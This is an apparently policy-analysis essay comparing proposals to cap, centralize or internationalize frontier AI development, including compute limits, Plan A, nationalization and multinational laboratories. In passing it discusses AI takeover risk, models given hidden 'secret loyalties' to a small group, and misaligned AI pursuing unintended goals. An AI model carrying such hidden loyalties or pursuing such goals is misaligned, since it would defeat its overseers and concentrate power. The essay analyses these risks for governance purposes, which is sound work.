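Verification would begin with a search for chips that companies have already bought. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity data, tips and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because a hidden cluster is dangerous however small its share of the world's chips. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the monitored sites, because no tamper-resistant device can yet confirm what a chip is doing. A site that couldn't prove it was using its chips within the rules would have to close. The United States and China would also run their own checks, since neither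 is likely to trust the agency completely.

Countries that stayed out of the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence and other measures failed to stop it, members could use cyberattacks or military force against its facilities. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate with them.

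### Plan A and its public research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a different deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, and presents it as a scenario. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, a summary in Japanese, the two countries agree in 2029 to stop developing new models while continuing to run existing ones. A consortium of most of the world's countries follows by 2030. From then until 2035, members let AI become gradually more capable, up to the level of top human experts. They keep it at that level until about 2040 while researchers work out how to make more capable systems safe.

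In the long term, Plan A therefore mainly limits what models can do, and uses control of compute as a way to enforce that limit. It also makes all AI research public, which is nearly the opposite of the MIRI agreement's approach. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that anyone could see the code and designs that an AI researcher sees, and run the same experiments. Countries would look at one another's work and negotiate bans on whatever they found too dangerous.

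Publication would help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It would also weaken the incentive to push ahead, since a company would pay for its discoveries and then share them with every competitor. But a secret project could use the published methods too, so Plan A depends heavily on finding hidden chips. The MIRI agreement would instead keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it would require policing what scientists study and tell each other.

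Both plans leave large numbers of chips in place, and if either agreement failed, a government could quickly switch those chips to training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might give other countries a decade or more to respond to a violation, but they would keep the chips so that people can keep using existing AI. Plan A addresses this risk through "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that breaks the deal can expect to lose its data centers.

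### A 15% limit on capabilities research

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a limit that could start with companies in one country. Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's compute spent on capabilities research, and auditors would check the verified disclosures described earlier. The company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. In their example, a 15% cap that begins in January 2027 adds about a year before the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration as AI takes over AI research.

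Dean and Larsen call this a rough estimate and are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. The estimate depends on an assumed starting date and on the assumptions that companies comply, that little capabilities work is hidden in other categories, and that having less compute for research slows progress.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. In the hypothetical disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, so a 15% cap cuts it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold each year, as OpenAI's has, capabilities research will return to its original compute in a little over 12 months. But safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in modeling a different policy, assumes that this effect is worth another 5% of compute. Adding 5 points to the 15% cap would shorten the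 calculated delay to about ten months.

That calculation assumes that progress is determined by how much compute a company has used, which may be wrong. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for experiments. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes that runaway software improvement can't happen without more hardware, so it can't be used to test whether a cap would prevent it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes an error in the other direction. Its model treats each new algorithm as if it also improved training the company had already finished, but the company would need scarce compute to train again.

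The 15% cap is much looser than the MIRI limit. It would leave OpenAI about 260,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of the company's compute at the end of 2025. At 30% of peak speed, these could reach the MIRI agreement's prohibited level in less than four hours and the American reporting threshold in about 15 days. Dean and Larsen think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to adopt either Plan A, the MIRI agreement, or something equally durable.

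### Whether a cap narrows the gap

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would make developers much more equal in their ability to do new training runs. OpenAI could no longer do the larger runs it now does routinely, and a small company with $1.9 million and the inspectors' approval could do the largest run allowed. If only new runs counted, the frontier would be open to far more developers than the five that lead it now.

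But the leaders would still have their old models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the limit to train, so a newcomer couldn't train another one in the same way, let alone match the best models of 2026. It could download Llama and adapt it, but the post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP is less than 0.3% of the compute Meta used to train it. Companies with better models whose weights they don't release could keep selling access to them for as long as the halt lasted, perhaps decades, without fear of a better-funded rival.

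The objection that caps freeze the current ranking is therefore largely right about companies under a strict limit. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, but that concerns countries and doesn't help a start-up. The halt does prevent the leaders from extending their advantage, which matters if they would otherwise have pulled further ahead. Plan A answers the objection better, because publishing the research and letting companies develop up to a common ceiling gives latecomers a way to catch up.

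A percentage cap preserves the ranking more directly. OpenAI had about 2.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and would still have 2.9 times as much for capabilities research if both could use only 15% of their compute for it. Companies with many customers might even benefit. A start-up with 10,000 chips and no product could use only 1,500 to develop its first model, and would have to rent out the rest, use them for safety research or leave them idle. An exemption for smaller companies would solve this, and Dean and Larsen consider how to apply their cap only to frontier companies. The exempt companies could then gain on the leaders, which would be good for competition but make the slowdown less effective.

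*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a fixed limit on each company's total research compute, a progressive tax on compute use below that limit, and a separate limit on single training runs. The largest developers would pay the most tax per unit of compute, which would probably narrow the gap between them and smaller developers. They can also best afford the tax, but they couldn't pay to exceed the fixed limit.

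How a compute cap affects competition between countries depends on whose companies must comply. A cap on American companies alone would let Chinese companies gain ground, but estimates of how quickly differ. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up after about six months of a complete American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months but estimates that catching up would take about a year, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods and would have less to copy during a pause.

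ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports the longer estimate. It finds that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It adds that each step in capability takes several times more compute, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

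Chinese critics have the opposite worry, that a slowdown would lock in American dominance. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper was responding to a general appeal, not to a cap. The charge would be harder to make against the MIRI agreement, which gives China a veto, but a country with no frontier developer and no seat on the council could fairly make it against both the American and Chinese governments.

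### Why the limits keep moving down

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute required for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require 10^22 FLOP a little more than four years from now, so a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall a hundredfold over that period.

The cluster limit would have to fall as well. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so 16 of them equal 48 to 160 home computers. With the same threefold gain each year, a single home computer would be able to do what that cluster does today in about three and a half to four and a half years. A cap that begins with a few hundred data centers could then extend to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor these and think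 it would be wrong to try.

They rely mainly on the research restrictions, reasoning that the limits need not fall if algorithms stop improving. They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could make the limits unsafe before the council had time to meet.

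Gundlach and colleagues found that small models gain less from better algorithms than large ones. If that pattern continues, home computers might take much longer to become a threat than these average rates suggest, and the argument for restricting research is weaker. However, a halt lasting decades would still leave plenty of time for the limits to become outdated.

A percentage cap has a related problem, because it allows more compute for capabilities research as a company's total compute grows. If the total quadruples in a year, keeping that research at the same amount of compute means cutting its share from 15% to less than 4%. Someone has to decide on each reduction, over the objections of companies that have just bought the chips.

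### The power to enforce a cap

Under the MIRI agreement, governments would move most of the world's AI chips into a limited number of sites. Current owners could keep their chips, so the agreement would concentrate control more than ownership. If inspectors closed a site, its owner could not legally use a large cluster elsewhere. Smaller owners might find it easier to rent from the big cloud companies than to run a monitored site, which would concentrate ownership too.

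Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralized chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their main reply is that they otherwise expect a private company to build superintelligence, with perhaps one to ten people controlling it. If so, even a very intrusive agency could leave power more widely shared. This reply is much weaker for anyone who thinks that superintelligence is decades away or that several companies would reach it together, because the agency's powers would begin immediately.

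The use of force is the hardest part of the agreement to defend. MIRI argues that a government might attack even with a treaty in place if it believed another was about to create superintelligence, and that the agreement gives it other options first. A member that used force would have to explain publicly why, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped. These conditions are sensible, but the Executive Council would review whether the attack was justified, and because it works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A small country that had never joined could be bombed for training a model, and only the two strongest powers would review its case.

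Plan A spreads the means of enforcement more widely. Its consortium would place compute and robot factories in third countries, so that no single country or company could control them all. But mutually assured compute destruction also relies on force or the threat of it, which has to work fast. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long if AI was improving itself quickly. The violator could also copy its models and methods elsewhere just before it lost its data centers. Forethought suggests adding guardrails to AI systems worldwide so that nobody can use them to search for weaknesses in the verification equipment.

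Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of occurring, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. A collapse would also come after years of building chips, so a race could restart much faster than before.

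A cap on research compute within one country wouldn't need military force, and it might leave officials with less discretion than they used against Anthropic in June 2026. The AI Futures Project argues that a government can't use such a cap to punish one company it dislikes, because the same percentage applies to every frontier developer. A government could more easily abuse a rule that let officials judge whether each model was safe enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also prefers compute caps to rules that block models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

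This is an advantage, but equal treatment also depends on the auditors. Because the definition of capabilities research is imprecise, an auditor under political pressure could apply it strictly at one company and loosely at another. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would shift compute away from risky research only once automated AI research passed a threshold set in advance. They also want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. A published threshold would make selective enforcement easier to notice if someone other than the enforcer could check whether the industry had crossed it.

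### One developer, several or none

The designs differ in how many organizations may still train the most capable models.

| Design | Main limit | Developers allowed at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Compute per AI system | None above the cap |
| A cap paired with an international laboratory | Compute for everyone else | One |
| The MIRI agreement | Compute, cluster size and research | None above 10^24 FLOP, many below it with approval |
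| Plan A | Capability, after an initial pause | None during the pause, then dozens up to a common ceiling |
| The 15% cap | Share of compute for capabilities research | Several, as now |

Only the proposal that pairs a cap with a laboratory would centralize AI development. The MIRI agreement would let the two governments stop everyone's training but give them no special right to exceed the limit, so it would create strong central control without a central developer.

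The number of developers could change once a cap was in place. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international deal such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement, so a national cap that allowed several developers could later allow none. The MIRI agreement could go from allowing none to allowing one, because Scher and colleagues list the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. They don't specify whether other developers could resume at the same time, and the Executive Council would presumably decide.

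## A national project under government control

A government doesn't need a treaty to take control of the AI companies on its own territory. People call this nationalization, but the word covers at least four arrangements, only one of which results in a single project.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | Frontier developers afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and votes if its shares carry them | As many as before |
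| Directive powers | The ability to give private companies orders | As many as before, unless it orders one to stop |
| State ownership of several laboratories | Full control of each | As many as before, while they keep competing |
| One merged project | Full control of the only project | One |

Only the merged project meets Davidson's definition of centralized development. State ownership of several laboratories comes close in one respect, because a government that owned all five leading developers could close four of them at any time. Until it did, five separate teams would still be training models and could find faults in one another's work.

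### Stakes, board seats and instructions

The United States has already tried government equity stakes outside AI development. The Trump administration converted promised grants into roughly 10% of Intel and obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it unusual power over the company's operations, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). On June 5, 2026, Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake (Buntz, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, 2026). In July, Masnick cited reports that OpenAI was discussing a 5% government stake (*The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026).

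A stake that small would bring in money but very little influence over the company, and OpenAI would still have the same competitors. The stated purpose was to share the gains from AI with the public, which has little to do with safety. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that giving up a small equity stake may cost a company less than later antitrust action or punitive regulation. He worries that a government with shares in a company will hesitate to investigate it, so he wants a separate public fund to hold them, with limited voting rights or none. Buntz also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicts that foreigners would distrust a partly state-owned American AI company the way Americans distrust Huawei.

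Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock to a public fund. The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions. According to NewsX's *'AI Will Curate Reality'*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, and that billionaires shouldn't decide the technology's future behind closed doors. He therefore wants democratic control as well as shared wealth. The companies would remain separate, but a single shareholder with half the stock in each could probably get them to stop competing.

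David Sacks replied that government-controlled AI would become a tool for censorship and surveillance, and R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control as well as ownership. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking half a company's stock without payment violates the Fifth Amendment, regardless of what Congress calls it. The Supreme Court found a taking even when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. The government could avoid this problem by paying for the shares, which would be extremely expensive, or by pressing companies to hand them over voluntarily.

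The right's stakes and the left's both make the government a part-owner, but a 5% holding without a veto gives it much less control than a 50% holding with one. Reason treats the two as the same thing under different names, despite this difference.

A government can also direct companies it doesn't own. In 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently because of its cyber capabilities and because Anthropic might not have enough compute to serve both the added customers and the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that no law authorized the request and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a more formal use of the government's power to direct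 companies.

The US government usually owns no part of defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing but still exerts great control over them, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The government is their main buyer, decides who gets security clearances, places its own staff in their facilities, and can make them fill its orders first. They remain separate companies and compete for contracts.

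### Ackerman's case for confiscation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued for full state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published by the news outlet Zeteo on October 30. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few "oligarchs" shouldn't control it while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. Many readers thought he wanted the government to buy the companies out. He corrected them three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), writing that the owners should get nothing and that nationalization is a "sovereignty question" the people must win.

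Democratic control is his main motive, but safety is also part of his case. He cites an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, though he suspects that such forecasts may be marketing. Either possibility would be a reason to distrust the owners, but if the forecast is right, the technology itself is dangerous. A change of owner wouldn't fix that, because the same researchers might go on training the same models.

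Some of Ackerman's evidence is weaker than it sounds. He writes that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because the company's draft bill would let regulators block releases above that level. The draft uses nearly the same figures as California's definition of catastrophic risk. Such a threshold sets the point at which a special power applies, and harm below it can still lead to lawsuits or prosecution.

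The Defense Production Act, which he proposes using, probably isn't strong enough either. Its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Confiscation would therefore need a new law, which would face the same constitutional objection as Sanders's tax. If the law survived, the government would own several competing laboratories unless it also merged them.

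Similar ideas have reached Italy, where the Five Star Movement's program calls for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that this confuses public ownership with national control over data and security, which private Italian or European firms could also provide. The article also reports a claim by Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, that OpenAI and Anthropic have become more open to government involvement because they want help with their legal liabilities and finances. Karp competes for some of the same government business, so his word alone doesn't establish this. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project," though he thought it unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid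 the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known forecast of a merged project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to step in as AI approached general intelligence or superintelligence. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, he predicted that Washington would bring the laboratories and leading cloud companies into a voluntary consortium that it orchestrated. He was motivated by national security, because he thought superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and feared that China might get it first.

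Of the prominent examples, this is the closest to centralized development, even though the companies would join voluntarily. Whether it would qualify depends on what "fold" means. A consortium that trained one model with everyone's chips would be a single project. If the members shared security and government funding but each kept its own training runs, it would resemble the defense industry.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), as MeriTalk reported. When Axios (2025) asked what this would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to be contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather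 the American government have it than the Chinese. The motive was to beat China, and safety was something to deal with along the way.

As Kuiken describes it, the program is a form of defense contracting. The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't settle how centralized the program would be, because the original project also used contractors, such as DuPont, but put them under one Army command. The contracts would have to specify whether a company could keep training its own frontier models. The commission didn't specify that the program would be a single laboratory, so citing its recommendation as a plan for one relies on an assumption.

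### How one Western project would compare with several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the fullest analysis of an actual merger, Hadshar and Davidson examine four effects. They mostly treat "Western" as American because they expect no country other than the US and China to have a plausible AGI developer in time.

The clearest benefit of a single project is less racing within the West. A company that fears its competitors has a reason to cut corners on safety, and a single project would have no Western competitors. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also make companies safer if it leads them to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research. The main uncertainty is whether those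 benefits outweigh the pressure to rush. A commenter on the note saw no sign that they do, writing that there had been little sharing in the previous year of safety research that companies could use in their products.

A merged project could ease or intensify the race with China. By pooling compute, it could get further ahead and then slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute has recently grown fourfold a year, so a merger would provide a one-time gain equal to about 11 months of growth. Some of those chips would still have to serve customers.

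China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. It could also try harder to steal American models or even blockade Taiwan. The American project might lose time to bureaucracy, and politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause. Another commenter questioned the assumed speedup, because two teams with identical compute can progress at very different rates depending on how they hire, choose research and fix failed training runs. The main uncertainty is how much China would accelerate. A 2025 paper co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt is pessimistic, warning that an AGI Manhattan Project "risks prompting hostile countermeasures" (Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025)).

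Information security has a similar trade-off. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think centralization would protect models better from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they say they aren't experts on this. If it couldn't, the case for one project would be much stronger.

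The main drawback of a national project is that it concentrates power. Without competitors, its leaders might find it easier to give its models "secret loyalties," hidden tendencies to serve a small group, because few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. In the worst case, that group could use the models to stage a coup. The original Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Bostrom notes that Harry Truman didn't know about it as vice president.

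Good design would reduce this danger, but it is unclear by how much. For example, the project could be limited to pre-training and safety testing, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. But while a company in a competitive market sells good products because it would otherwise lose customers, a monopoly would provide good models only because a rule required it, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the rule.

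Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralization is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They add that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is below 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, provided it would be substantially safer.

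They also reject the claim that a merger will happen anyway. Rising training costs push toward fewer projects, but not necessarily just one, since two companies can both recover their costs if total revenue is more than double the cost of one project. The leader might pull far ahead once AI automates AI research, but the government could require it to sell cheap access to its models. The government could also require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

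### More projects and more chances of a catastrophe

The strongest reply to the note came from the commenter who regards very involved regulation as centralization, and it concerns the number of attempts to build AGI. If each new AGI is like a ball drawn from an urn that contains some catastrophic ones, more projects mean more draws, even if none of them is racing. The commenter thought one catastrophic AGI would do more harm than a good one could undo, because people are easier to kill or extort than to protect. The commenter wanted someone to inspect each system and use the safe ones for safety research before anyone built another.

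If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A merged project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as each of the five to be worse overall. This is a serious argument for centralization on safety grounds.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the projects are independent. If all five use similar training methods with the same hidden flaw, they may all fail together, and the total risk could be close to 5% however many projects there are. A single project may also train many models. Five projects that build one system each create fewer chances of failure than one project that builds ten, so the risk depends mostly on how many dangerous systems people build and how carefully they check each one.

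Davidson answered that one good laboratory might save the rest. It could find a way to make AI safe and share the method, or produce convincing evidence that standard training methods lead to power-seeking AI, which would make every developer and regulator more careful. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved the problem than one project with a 40% chance of solving it, because the single project leaves a 60% chance that nobody has a solution.

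The commenter gave a shared solution a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that a company would give such valuable knowledge to its competitors. Davidson replied that a company could use safe AI in other ways, such as testing whether other companies' models were safe. He thought the good laboratory's influence would probably matter more then and for the next few years, but that the balance could reverse once AI was able to design world-ending weapons. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Several projects might be better while mistakes are recoverable and a single project better later, although merging them would probably be hardest then.

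The same commenter applied the argument to theft. A spy with a 50% chance of hacking one central project might have only a 33% chance against each of three companies, because the spy's effort would be less effective when split. But the chance of at least one success would still be about 70%. Each company's risk would have to fall to about 21% for the three together to be as secure as the single project. The spy could also concentrate on the company with the weakest security. The numbers are invented, and a spy gains less by stealing from the least secure company if its models are far behind the leader's. Still, the example supports mandatory security standards for all frontier developers, whether or not they are merged.

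Another participant worried more about a single misaligned system with no equals than about one misaligned system among several powerful safe ones. The safe systems' ability to stop the misaligned one depends on whether defense can keep up with attack, which Davidson and the first commenter also disagree about.

### Private companies with owners around the world

Bostrom argues that private companies should keep developing AGI, but that people, pension funds and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in them, a model he calls "open global investment." The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to seize the companies or tax them punitively. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect. He also notes that the industry already roughly resembles it, so the simplest way to follow his advice is to resist nationalization.

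His main objection to nationalization is that a project owned by the American public would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares such a project with global stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, so by this measure it is somewhat more equal than the national project, even though the rich dominate it.

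The comparison works better for money than for control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If the special shares were 1% of the total, their holders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but founders rarely choose that. A poor American has a small say in national elections but would have no vote at a shareholders' meeting without buying shares.

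Wide ownership might also ease the race between countries. Bostrom would let foreign governments and their citizens buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, so that Chinese investors would profit from an American success and have some say in it. He expects this to make China's own projects somewhat less urgent, not to make China abandon them. Domestic and foreign elites who invested in the companies would have a reason to oppose confiscation.

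AI companies may need that protection more than defense contractors do, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public may blame them for job losses. The 2026 proposals fit this prediction well. Bostrom suggests spreading data centers across countries and perhaps adding multiparty control, so that the data centers would run only while enough foreign governments kept sending approval. Together, those governments could stop an American seizure. The US government would probably not agree, since it now licenses chip exports partly to limit who can use compute abroad.

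Ordinary regulation would be too slow during a rapid rise to superintelligence, so Bostrom thinks the government might have to place representatives inside an AI company or become its partner. He still prefers this to a government-run project, because the company and the government could check each other.

Private ownership doesn't guarantee several developers. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or many. In the single-company version, the government could waive antitrust law, restrict competitors' access to chips and license only its chosen firm, and that firm could buy its competitors. Development would then be centralized under private ownership. The company could pause for safety work without fear of being overtaken by a domestic competitor, but there would be no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes.

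## An international laboratory

A laboratory owned by several governments could leave AI development more concentrated than it is today, or slightly less. As with the public laboratory discussed earlier, this depends mainly on whether the founding rules forbid everyone else to train comparable models. If they do, the number of frontier developers falls to one. If they don't, it rises by one, provided the laboratory can keep up with the others. Its budget, membership and voting rules determine who controls the laboratory, but they don't change the number of developers.

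Two designs would restrict work outside the international project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory and a worldwide ban on similar work elsewhere. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes "Intelsat for AGI", an American-led consortium whose members would stop competing with it. It is modeled on Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network.

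Two other proposals would create a new AI developer without banning anything. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a 29-author memo hosted by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their resources. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a plan for a European-led institution.

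| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Oxford blueprint | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea; others can buy in | "Bridge powers" with AI talent and industry, without the US and China | EU and associated countries, UK, Switzerland, Canada |
| Funding | Member states, no budget given | Members and companies buy equity | Money, computers, data or staff from members | €30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, governments and companies |
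| Compute | One secure site, or a network of fewer than ten | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Pooled public computers and a few core facilities | About €25 billion of the budget for data centers |
| Voting | No rule given | By equity, with 52% for the US | Left to the founders | Partly by investment, with supermajorities for major decisions |
| Access to results | All members, after safety checks | Profits for investors; some profit and limited model access for cooperative non-members | Left to the founders, probably licenses | Open release, or licenses for vetted companies |
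| Rule for outsiders | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Members need approval above 10^27 FLOP; countries that exceed it without approval lose AI trade | None | None |

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

MAGIC's ban would rely on the same chokepoints as the compute caps. Cloud companies would refuse to run anything above 10^24 FLOP, and members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't sign. OpenAI had already used more than ten times that much compute to train GPT-4, so the ban would have stopped companies from repeating work they had finished, as well as from using even more compute.

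Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking a finished model is too late, because it may become dangerous during training. They conclude that someone must watch each run and be able to abort it, and that this requires a monopoly. The monopoly doesn't follow, because inspectors with the power to halt a run could watch five companies, roughly as they would under a strict licensing system.

Their better argument concerns what the laboratory would build. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make equally capable ones that it could prove safe, and move on only if it succeeded. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They admit that there is little evidence yet for these safer designs, and that ordinary, more capable models would outcompete them in a free market. A safe but weaker design may survive only if selling stronger ones is banned.

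*Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and promises "democratic oversight" of AI development. But Hausenloy and colleagues are much less precise about who decides what the laboratory builds than about who may not build advanced AI, and they specify no voting rule. They also set aside the question of whether countries would agree to the ban.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Plans that invoke CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would have opposite effects on the concentration of AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a facility that would centralize frontier training runs, alongside an agency that monitors compute. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants to merge frontier efforts into one secure project. Chatham House suggests a body that could arrange for researchers to test companies' models. Such a body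 wouldn't need to train any frontier models itself. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a call for a single European center with CERN's independence and stability.

In proposing MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for controlling a technology by concentrating its equipment, but CERN controls only its own machines. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran the world's most powerful collider for more than two decades while CERN was operating. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, whereas MAGIC's scientists would face prison for disclosing classified findings.

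CERN's members have one vote each, however much they pay, and they can leave. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Neither had to give up particle physics. A country that left MAGIC, however, would lose its share of the benefits and could face export controls if it did the research itself. Equal voting has worked at CERN partly because no member's security depends on the outcome. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead weight votes partly by investment, and they want clear rules for suspending or expelling a member that leaks technology or obstructs the work.

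### The laboratory as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives an unusual reason to care who governs the first project to build AGI. If the project's researchers can make AGI follow chosen principles, its board has the final say over those principles by default. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries and keep anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a world government in practice, and it alone would decide whether to give power back.

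How likely a project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its government can take it over by force. Other countries might restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would have less leverage over a consortium that already included the chipmaking countries. On this reasoning, a consortium is the most likely of the three to end up ruling the world, and it is also the one Forethought would prefer in that role.

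Forethought prefers an international laboratory because several governments could resist a member government that turned authoritarian. Forethought would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to accept a global vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. Forethought further argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it by only about one. The argument depends on every tenfold increase being equally valuable, which the billions of people left out have little reason to accept.

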